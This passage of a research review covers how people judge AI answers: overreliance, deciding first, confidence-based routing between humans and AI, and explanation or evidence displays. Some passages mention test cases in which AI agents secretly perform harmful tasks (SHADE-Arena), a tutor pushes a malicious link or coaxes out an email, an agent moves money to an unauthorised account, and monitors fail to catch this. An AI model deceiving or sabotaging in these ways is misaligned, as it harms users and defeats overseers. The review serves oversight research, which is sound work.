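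Catching up to 75 percent can't explain the whole pattern. It would have made judges equally confident in right and wrong answers, and evidence from the web should then have raised their confidence in the right ones and lowered it in the wrong ones to below 75 percent. If the evidence had pushed equally hard in both directions, a judge who learned as much as these judges did would have finished at about 81 percent on right answers and 68 percent on wrong ones. The judges actually finished at 88 and 78 percent, as we would expect from a sensible judge who believed that the AI was right about 83 percent of the time. The judges never learned the true figure, and "most of the time" could easily mean 83 percent. So we can tell from the final probabilities that judges trusted GPT-4 too much, but not whether they misread the evidence or overestimated the AI.

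The web might also have misled the judges. GPT-4 learned from text much like the pages they were reading, so a wrong or easily misunderstood source could lead both to the same mistake. This may have happened on some questions, but the people who searched without seeing GPT-4's answer provide some evidence that it didn't happen on all of them.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but judges may instead have overestimated the AI, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two. Telling judges the 75 percent figure would make the second explanation much less likely. A more direct test would show half the judges an argument for A and the other half an argument for B on the same question, then compare which web pages they opened and what they concluded from them.

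### Ten people who never saw the answer

Recchia and colleagues found that the ten people who researched the questions without any AI answer averaged 73 percent, about the same as the judges who saw GPT-4's answers. With only ten people, the true average for such judges could be anywhere from about 64 to 82 percent, so the AI's answers could have raised or lowered scores by several points without the experiment detecting it.

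The ten people's scores varied widely. Two of them got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right (90 and 88 percent), more than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Two others scored 58 and 50 percent, lower than 98 percent of the main group. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary, was 12 points for the ten but only 4 to 6 points for judges who saw GPT-4's answers. Luck alone can produce a standard deviation of about 6 points among equally skilled people answering 48 questions, so the judges who saw GPT-4's answers performed almost as if they all had the same ability.

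Seeing the answer may have brought weak researchers up, and strong ones down, to GPT-4's level. If the AI's answers made no difference and the groups were otherwise alike, there would be less than a 1% chance that the top two of all 116 people were both among these ten. However, the experimenters recruited the ten separately instead of assigning them at random, and nobody had predicted this pattern. The top two might already have known some law or medicine.

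Their scores also help to test whether the web was misleading. Someone who got 43 of the 48 questions right made only five mistakes, so they must have correctly answered at least seven of the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong. The runner-up must have correctly answered at least six. Guessing on those 12 would also give about six correct answers, but it would explain these scores only if they made no mistakes on the other 36. It is more likely that a good researcher could find out that GPT-4 was wrong on many of the 12.

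Recchia and colleagues tried to teach GPT-4o to research questions the way the two best researchers did. They trained it on 72 of the pair's recorded searches, had it imitate such searches on 362 new questions, and asked it to answer using the results. It did no better than when they asked it the questions directly.

### When the judge can guess the answer

Hiding the AI's answer from judges may not prevent bias, because judges who can guess the answer may favour it anyway. Recchia and colleagues call this *implicit consultancy* and give the example of a judge who must decide whether a powerful model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. The judge knows without asking that the model will claim to be aligned, and may be inclined to believe it because the model has a good record on other tasks or because an employer is hoping for good news.

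The experiment doesn't test this worry, because every judge in the main groups saw the answer along with an argument for it. A guess at the AI's answer comes with no argument, so it may have less influence. Few of the ten people without AI could have guessed which Lojban sentence GPT-4 would prefer anyway. Recchia and colleagues suggest that other researchers show judges the AI's usual answer before testing a form of help, so that help that works only on unbiased judges fails in the laboratory instead of in use.

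### Deciding before seeing the answer

The obvious remedy, having judges commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, gives them no view to compare with the AI's if they can only guess 50–50. The Lojban judges did this in a sense, because they set the slider before they saw GPT-4's answer, but they hadn't done any research yet and most had little idea which sentence was correct.

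Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a commitment of this kind as one of three *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that interrupt people to make them think. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, people either made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

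The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on the questions that the AI got wrong, but people still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the gain of 19 points on this quarter of the questions was mostly offset by a loss of five points on the other three-quarters. It stayed far below the AI's 75 percent.

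These figures combine all three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. The task also suited these designs, because the AI's errors came from failing to recognise food in a photograph, and participants could see the food for themselves. More time to think wouldn't help a judge who knows no Lojban work out what *krixa* means.

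The forcing designs were also less popular. On a five-point scale, participants rated their complexity at 2.95, compared with 2.64 for an immediate suggestion. People did best on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted least. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2 to 11 percent, while for other participants it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. Yet it was the people who enjoy effortful thinking who liked the forcing designs significantly less than an immediate suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues therefore propose forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

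### Tests with language models

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors worked through written cases, and other doctors marked their diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group first wrote their own answers using conventional sources such as Google, then consulted the AI and could revise what they had written.

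Doctors who answered first scored 75 percent before consulting the AI and 82 percent after. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85 percent, but the difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who used the AI from the start scored significantly better, by 8.9 points. GPT-4 alone scored 87 percent according to the trial's results section and 90 percent according to its abstract. Neither group of doctors did significantly worse than GPT-4 alone.

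Answering first may have made doctors stick to their own views, as the research on egocentric discounting would predict, and that is a disadvantage when the AI is more accurate than they are. But Everett and colleagues do not separate out the cases where GPT-4 was wrong, so answering first could have helped doctors catch its errors and still lowered their average.

In the trial, doctors who answered first then pasted their answers into GPT-4 along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that it was drawing on the doctor's answers anyway. A judge who wants a second opinion should give the AI only the case, because its agreement means little if it has already seen the judge's answer.

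Another approach makes people reflect after they have seen part of the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing before they could see its draft. Some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both may not have helped, and may even have been harmful. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful than the questions about assumptions, so their opinions were a poor guide to what worked.

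A better test of deciding first would have the Lojban judges research the question for twenty minutes, record an answer, and only then see GPT-4's. Suppose such a judge is right 73 percent of the time, like the ten people without AI, and their errors are unrelated to GPT-4's. Out of 100 questions, the two would disagree on about 38, with GPT-4 right on 20 of these and the judge right on 18. The judge still couldn't beat GPT-4 by always taking the same side. But the disagreements would include 18 of GPT-4's 25 errors, so the judge would know where more research was most likely to help. If the same web pages misled both, fewer of the errors would show up as disagreements.

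## Choosing which cases the judge sees

The Lojban judges had to work through all 48 questions, although GPT-4 had got 36 of them right. If we could tell in advance which answers were doubtful, judges could spend their time on only those. *Routing*, which some papers call hybridization, means deciding case by case whether to use the AI's answer or the judge's.

### How routing works

Routing usually starts with an estimate of how confident the AI is. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times and took its most common answer. They could then estimate its confidence by asking the model how sure it was and averaging the figures it gave, or by counting how many of the 20 answers matched the most common one. If 14 matched, its confidence was 70 percent.

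The next step is to *calibrate* these figures, which means adjusting them to match how often the AI is right. Researchers can do this by checking a sample of answers against an answer key. If answers with 95 percent confidence are right only 80 percent of the time, they treat "95" as 80 from then on. Xu and colleagues used 40 percent of their questions for calibration and tested the result on the rest.

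Finally, the researchers set a threshold for the AI's confidence. The AI answers every case above it, and people answer every case below it. The researchers try many values on the sample and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy. A more cautious rule also requires the person to be confident before using their answer, and a simpler one uses whichever answer has the higher calibrated confidence.

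### Calibrated but useless

An AI can be perfectly calibrated and still give a router no information about which cases to send to the judge. The AI described earlier is right on 95 percent of one half of the questions and 55 percent of the other half, or 75 percent overall. The table shows three ways it might state its confidence.

| Confidence on the easier half | Confidence on the harder half | Calibrated? | AUROC |
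|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | Yes | 0.50 |
| 95% | 55% | Yes | 0.77 |
| 99% | 90% | No | 0.77 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right, and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

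An AI that states 75 percent confidence on every question is calibrated, because it is right 75 percent of the time. But any threshold would send the judge either all of the questions or none, and recalibrating wouldn't help, because every question would still have the same confidence. If the AI instead states 95 percent on the easier half and 55 percent on the harder half, a router can send only the harder half to a judge who is 60 percent reliable, and the two together will reach the 77.5 percent calculated earlier. The overconfident version in the last row works just as well after calibration changes 99 to 95 and 90 to 55.

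Real models fall between these extremes. Shi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for the confidence stated by Claude Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Xu and colleagues had people and GPT-5-mini read three sets of transcripts and decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously. They tried 39 ways of computing confidence, and all 39 had an AUROC of about 0.50 on these transcripts. In one set, SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does an office job and may secretly carry out a harmful task as well. GPT-5-mini judged only 59 percent of these transcripts correctly, but its confidence stayed high.

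Pooling results from different tasks can also make a model's confidence look more accurate than it is within a single task. Its confidence may correctly be higher for reading comprehension than for specialist exam questions, yet not show which of its reading answers are wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, calibrated confidence was off by 4 to 9 percentage points when they pooled all the tasks, but by 14 to 18 points within a single task. Someone who reviews only one kind of case would face the larger error.

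### The judge gets the hard cases

Routing changes how much the judge should trust the AI. Suppose a router lets the AI decide the half of the questions that it gets 95 percent right, and sends the judge the other half, which the AI gets 55 percent right. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time on those questions should override the AI when they disagree. Telling this judge that the AI is "correct most of the time" describes its overall record accurately but is bad advice for the cases the judge sees.

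The drop can be much larger. Xu and colleagues picked out the questions in each dataset on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. It was right on 37.7 percent of those in the test, compared with 68.9 percent of all test questions. (It could score below 50 percent because many questions had more than two possible answers.) To match the AI's score on all test questions, a judge must correct its wrong answers at 2.2 times the rate at which they change its right answers to wrong ones. To match its score on the unsure questions, the judge needs to correct wrong answers at only 0.6 times the rate at which they change right ones.

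But the judges also found these questions harder. Individuals working without help got 28.4 percent of them right, compared with 43.5 percent of the full set. And the judge never sees the cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

### Small gains over the AI alone

Xu and colleagues assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, including science exams, logic puzzles, long stories, factual searches and transcripts of possible deception. They recruited 420 people online and used the majority answer from at least three of them for each question. After dropping one source on which GPT-5-mini was almost always right, they tested routing on 952 questions. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9 percent, the judges 49.9 percent, and the best routing rule 69.3 percent, which is four more right answers than GPT-5-mini got alone.

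The table shows why the router gained so little.

| | Questions | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 81% |
| Only the AI right | 266 | 77% |
| Only the judges right | 85 | 65% |
| Neither right | 211 | 52% |

A router needs to find the 85 questions (8.9 percent) that only the judges got right. But the AI was least confident about questions that neither it nor the judges got right, and sending those to the judges uses their time without improving the score. Raising the threshold to catch more of the 85 also sends the judges questions that only the AI got right, and there are three times as many of those. The router sent the judges only 9 of the 85. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test answers, would have scored only 69.5 percent.

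The experiment was too small to show whether the 0.4-point gain was real. Xu and colleagues had planned for a larger effect, like the rise from 87.7 to 89.3 percent that Jain and colleagues achieved by routing on a fact-checking task.

Shi and colleagues tested routing where it had a better chance of working, on 3,957 questions that people answered nearly as accurately as the AI. Their 416 raters judged, among other things, whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and whether statements about different cultures were true. Groups of three unassisted raters scored 62.5 percent and Sonnet scored 65.3 percent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0 percent.

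The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of judges with an AI. For each combination, they reported whichever routing rule did best on the test questions. The average result was still 0.3 points below the better of the judges and the AI. This is a demanding comparison, since in practice nobody would know beforehand which of the two was better at each task. On all the test questions combined, a simple rule that followed whichever side agreed more among itself raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0 percent to 67.9 percent, a gain of 0.9 points out of the 12 available on those questions.

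Many of the missed opportunities were errors that the AI made every time. On unsafe requests to the household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 questions that the judges got right. A router that measures confidence by how often the AI's answers agree will leave these questions with the AI, and cross-examination has the same weakness. Shi and colleagues tried measures based on the internal workings of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, but none consistently beat the better of the judges and the model.

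Another approach is to assign each question to a person or an AI according to its type. Xu and colleagues found that in conversations with an AI tutor that might have a hidden aim, people caught attempts to coax out a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini caught suspicious links. In factual searches, the 12 questions that only people got right could all be answered with a single lookup. Shi and colleagues turned such patterns into instructions for a language model, which read each question and assigned it to one or the other. On average, this scored about a point lower than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the patterns were based on only a handful of questions, so they may have been coincidences, or they may hold only for the tasks they came from.

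### Showing two candidate answers

If the questions that reach the judge are hard for everyone, the judge may need help with them. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to each question it was unsure about, with a short explanation of each answer. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's 37.7 percent. The accuracy of majority votes rose less, from 35.2 to 38.5 percent.

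| Individual accuracy on the unsure questions | Without help | With two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

Xu and colleagues call this pattern overreliance because the candidates helped significantly only where the AI was right. But if overreliance in the strict sense had been the main effect, accuracy should have fallen where the AI was wrong. Instead it rose by 5.3 points, though that rise could be due to chance.

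The label "AI wrong" is also slightly misleading. It means that the most common of the AI's 20 answers was wrong, but the judges saw two candidates that the model had produced separately, and one of them might be right. In these cases, judges adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61 percent of the time, and 22 percent of those choices were correct. Judges who rejected the suggestions were correct slightly more often, 28.9 percent of the time, but they may have known more to begin with.

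Some strict over-reliance probably occurred. Xu and colleagues found 15 questions that most unassisted judges answered correctly but most judges answered incorrectly after seeing two wrong candidates. On 18 others, most judges were right despite seeing two wrong candidates. With about three people per question, some of these differences must be due to chance. On another 20 questions, one candidate was right but most judges still answered incorrectly. In this group, the right answer to the logic puzzles and science questions was often listed second.

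Even excellent help on the unsure questions could not have raised the overall score much. If someone had always picked the right answer when either the unassisted judges or the AI had it, they would have gotten 19 more of the 122 questions right, which would add two percentage points to the score on the full set of 952.

### Splitting a question into parts

Xu and colleagues also tried sending parts of a question to people. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them all, and flagged those where its confidence was below 80 percent. People answered the flagged ones, about a fifth of the total, and GPT-5-mini combined everything into a final answer.

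This method suits questions made of separate facts. For example, one question asked for a politician who joined a BBC council in the same year as two other events, and a person can look up each event without answering the whole question. On 20 such factual questions, the method got 11 right, compared with 9 for unassisted judges and 6 for the AI alone. On 16 questions about long stories, it got 10 right and unassisted judges got 6. However, the AI alone also got 10, and people answered almost none of the story subtasks, so human judgement contributed little to that result.

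On 12 graduate-level science questions, the method got one right, while unassisted judges got six. These questions require several pieces of expert reasoning at once, and the AI was sometimes confident and wrong about every step. When it flagged nothing, people had no obvious place to intervene.

The method also got all 17 deception questions wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the subtasks covered spreadsheet columns and payment checks. Guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the final answers probably didn't address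 the questions.

Shi and colleagues revised the method so that the AI had to state the overall aim and explain how each subtask related to it, and judges also reviewed the final answer. Judges then scored 72 percent on the SHADE-Arena transcripts, compared with about 61 percent without help. The total failure on deception therefore came from how the AI had split the questions. But Gemini, which produced the subtasks, also scored 72 percent by itself. The AI had often done nearly all the work before the judges began. On the questions about cultures, it had already filled in 96 percent of the subtasks.

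### Help that removes the judge's corrections

On their full set of questions, Shi and colleagues tested the revised subtasks and a version of the candidate method that showed up to three Sonnet answers in random order. The table compares groups of three judges with and without this help.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
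| AI wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| AI right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the judges corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. This looks much more like over-reliance than the result from Xu and colleagues does. Their judges saw only questions that the AI was unsure about, and without help they were right on just 19 percent of those it got wrong, so their accuracy on those questions had less room to fall.

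One question described a trading agent that bought shares after repeated insider tips. Its report to its manager mentioned the tips but said it had not acted on them directly. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, because it disclosed the role of the tips. Three unassisted judges agreed. Three others saw an argument that the report was an attempt to hide the real reason for the trade, and a weaker argument that it was a partial disclosure. All three called it deceptive, though they were less confident than the unassisted judges. Sonnet was unsure enough about this question that a router would have sent it to people, who would have corrected the error only if they had no help.

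This kind of help therefore works badly with routing. A router already uses the AI's answer in most of the cases the AI gets right, so it gains little from judges who have become better at agreeing with the AI. The router needs judges for the cases the AI gets wrong. Shi and colleagues found that after routing, candidate answers still lowered accuracy on those cases by 7.2 points. Subtasks lowered it by 1.7 points, which could be chance.

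These comparisons don't establish that the help caused the changes. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record that they assigned people at random. Each form of help also used a different model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the model. The assistants could not search the web, while the AI versions that set the benchmark could do so for the factual and cultural questions. The lack of web search may explain much of the 26-point drop on factual searches when judges saw candidate answers. It can't easily explain why judges also approved more of the unsafe robot plans, where accuracy fell from 90 percent to 81 percent with candidates and 85 percent with subtasks.

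### Predicting what a policy is worth

There are many ways to divide cases between people and an AI, and testing each one would be expensive. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) presents a way to predict the results of many of them from one experiment. About 1,500 Americans judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned a bonus for accuracy. They also saw a calibrated probability that each statement was true, from a version of GPT-4o without web access.

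The researchers measured how often people were right when the AI gave a statement a probability *x* of being true, and they call this accuracy *V(x)*. The AI alone will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. For each *x*, a designer can compare the two accuracies and use either people's judgments or the AI's, whichever are more accurate.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | Person who sees the probability |
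|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure and less accurate when it was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and to send the other statements to people. The researchers predict the accuracy of any policy by averaging the relevant figures over all the statements.

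To predict how well people do when they don't see the AI's probability for each statement, the paper assumes that only the average matters. If 57 percent of the statements sent to people are true, and people know this, they should do as well as if the AI had given every statement a probability of 57 percent. This wouldn't hold if, for example, people also found it easier to judge the statements that the AI was confident about.

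Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies on about 2,000 new participants. The AI alone would have scored 73.3 percent.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
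| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. Both routing policies beat the AI alone, so there was complementarity, though the gain was small. It helped that people could search the web and GPT-4o could not.

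Showing people the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points when they decided every case. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its prediction on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Routing had removed the cases where the prediction was informative, and a probability of 45 or 60 percent is of little use to a person. Statistically combining the AI's probabilities with people's own would have scored 75.3 percent, so a more elaborate way of combining the two would also have gained almost nothing. But these participants saw only a number, so the experiment can't show whether evidence or a good argument would have helped them with the uncertain cases.

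People did worse than the AI on cases where the AI was confident, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. People also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, but they still overrode the AI too often.

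The same method can estimate what happens as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which scored 86.4 percent with web access. The best policy then sends 13.9 percent of statements to people, down from 45.5 percent, and its gain over leaving everything to the AI is 0.4 points, down from 2.3.

Even that projection may be optimistic, because it assumes that people would do as well on the statements Sol is uncertain about as they did on statements to which GPT-4o had given the same probability. A statement that is still uncertain after a frontier model has searched the web may also be difficult for a person with a search engine. The answer key is becoming a problem too. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

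## Showing verdicts, explanations or evidence

An AI can show the judge its verdict, its confidence, its reasoning, the passages it found, or any combination of these. GPT-4 gave the Lojban judges a verdict and an argument. A different assistant might have given them only the dictionary entries for *klaku* and *krixa* and let them draw their own conclusion.

The more directly a display states a conclusion, the more it tends to help when the AI is right and to harm when the AI is wrong. Such displays therefore help most in cases where the AI is already right and judges are least needed. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers called them more "leading".

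### Explanations make people agree more

Researchers long hoped that explanations would help people notice when an AI's reasoning made no sense. Early experiments looked promising, because people who saw an AI's recommendations with explanations did better than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI would have done even better on its own, so the explanations might only have persuaded people to agree with it more often.

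Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 online participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the LSAT question.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone and the AI scored 84 percent. People who saw its recommendation and confidence scored 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88 percent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the book reviews or the LSAT either. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. This pattern did not hold on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see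 the AI's mistakes for themselves.

Better explanations didn't solve the problem. For the reviews, one of the researchers picked convincing phrases by hand, and people did no better with these than with the AI's own highlights. The researchers also tried explaining two possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but they still had to work out the right answer, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

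*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with the evidence behind them. Participants judged whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to be hard to check. One group had no help, one read ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, one read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, based on the same paragraphs, and one read both the paragraphs and ChatGPT's response. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78 percent of the claims. In the table, the overall figure for the last group is a rough calculation from the two rows above it.

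| | No help | Passages | Explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 87% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 43% |
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% | about 77% |
| Minutes per claim | not given | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Passages and explanations led to almost the same overall accuracy, and explanations saved a lot of time, but people who read explanations did much worse on ChatGPT's errors than people with no help. No group scored higher than the 78 percent they would have got by accepting every verdict without reading anything. Si and colleagues found no significant advantage in showing both passages and explanations, but with only 16 people in each group they could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

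The passages helped less with ChatGPT's errors than one might hope, partly because ChatGPT and the people who read the passages both did worse when the search had missed some of the necessary evidence. This happened for about a fifth of the claims. ChatGPT was right about 68 percent of these claims, compared with 80 percent of the others.

When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. A reader can catch this error without knowing anything about Hughes, but would have missed it in a better-written explanation.

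### Making an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the AI's answer with less effort than working it out themselves. In their view, it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer.

Two of their examples use the same kind of explanation, a highlighted piece of text. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted biography, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reader learns why the AI chose that answer but not whether it is right. The review might go on to call the film terrible, so the reader has to read the rest to check.

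The mazes that Vasconcelos and colleagues used are the clearest case, because following a drawn path is much quicker than finding one. Even here, checking the path can confirm the AI's answer but not refute it. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit, so a judge who finds such an error must still solve the maze. Similarly, an AI may give a bad reason for a right answer, and a judge who rejects the answer because of the bad reason will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

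An explanation must also cover the alternatives. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which is nearest. Showing a path to the AI's chosen exit doesn't answer this, but showing paths to all three would. Similarly, in the Lojban question, a dictionary entry confirming that *klaku* means "cry" would support GPT-4's answer, but the judge also needs the entry for *krixa* to know that the other sentence is worse.

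Fok and Weld tested their theory against 29 earlier results. In 21 of them, the explanations did not make the answer easy to check, and people with the AI did no better than the better of the two alone. In three more, people with the AI did better than either alone, which is called complementarity, but they also did so without explanations. Fok and Weld judged that the explanations made checking possible only in the remaining five, and all five showed complementarity. One of these was Anthropic's experiment with long stories, in which participants could search the text for the AI's quotations. The pattern fits the theory closely, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had come out, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

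### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources should make an answer easier to check if people open them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI answered every question and was right half the time, which participants didn't know. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

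The first two rows of the table give the results. The last two show the overall accuracy calculated for an AI that is right 50 or 90 percent of the time, assuming that people would respond to its right and wrong answers in the same way.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Overall, AI 50% accurate | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
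| Overall, AI 90% accurate | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Judges did best in the experiment when they saw only sources, but adding explanations would have helped if the AI had been more accurate. An experiment with an unusually unreliable AI can therefore make a display that sways judges less look better than it would be in ordinary use. But whichever display they saw, judges with the 90 percent accurate AI would score at least 15 points lower than if they had always accepted its answer.

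Participants opened at least one link in only 26 percent of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. The people who clicked may already have been more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Some participants wrote that seeing links made an answer more credible, which could do harm if the links were bad. The links in this experiment led to real pages that were mostly accurate.

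Three of the AI's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People were right 30 percent of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself and 17 percent when it didn't, so even with a contradiction in front of them, about 70 percent accepted the wrong answer. Because there were only three such explanations, other features of those questions might explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions, though this would not catch wrong explanations that are consistent.

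Showing people the relevant text avoids the problem of unopened links. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30 percent were wrong. People shown the three most relevant paragraphs were about as accurate as people given the whole article, and they were faster. People shown an AI's explanation were also fast, but they missed more of the errors. The researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. People might have missed fewer errors with an AI that was free to disagree.

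Explanations may also do less harm when the evidence is right beside them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on claims, and two documents they could open in the same window. Participants said the documents were the most useful information whether or not they also saw an explanation, though they used the documents less when they had an explanation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the experiment, explanations did not increase over-reliance. The task may have helped, because participants could either use the AI's verdict or ask for more research, so those with doubts didn't have to know the right answer.

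### Nine displays for one fact-checker

Jain and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of displays. They collected 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in reply to real users, and trained fact-checkers labeled each one accurate or inaccurate. They built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, copies out relevant quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence to get a majority verdict and a confidence score.

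The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI assistance, were right 75.1 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and a majority vote of the people was right 71.3 percent of the time. Routing, which used the people's answers for these sentences, corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced and raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

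Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with those 280 sentences, even though it had done worse on them than people had. They divided participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the AI, and each of the other nine saw a different display. One display showed only search results, and another added the selected quotations. Six showed different combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and the last showed two full reports with opposite verdicts.

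In a sample report about strawberries, the quotations say that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. The reasoning is that 58.8 mg is more than 40 mg, so strawberries are a good source. The verdict is "Accurate", with 95 percent confidence. A judge who sees only the quotations has all the facts but must compare the two numbers without help.

The table gives the average accuracy of individual participants on the 280 sentences. The figure marked "about" is an estimate from the other results in its row.

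| | All | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
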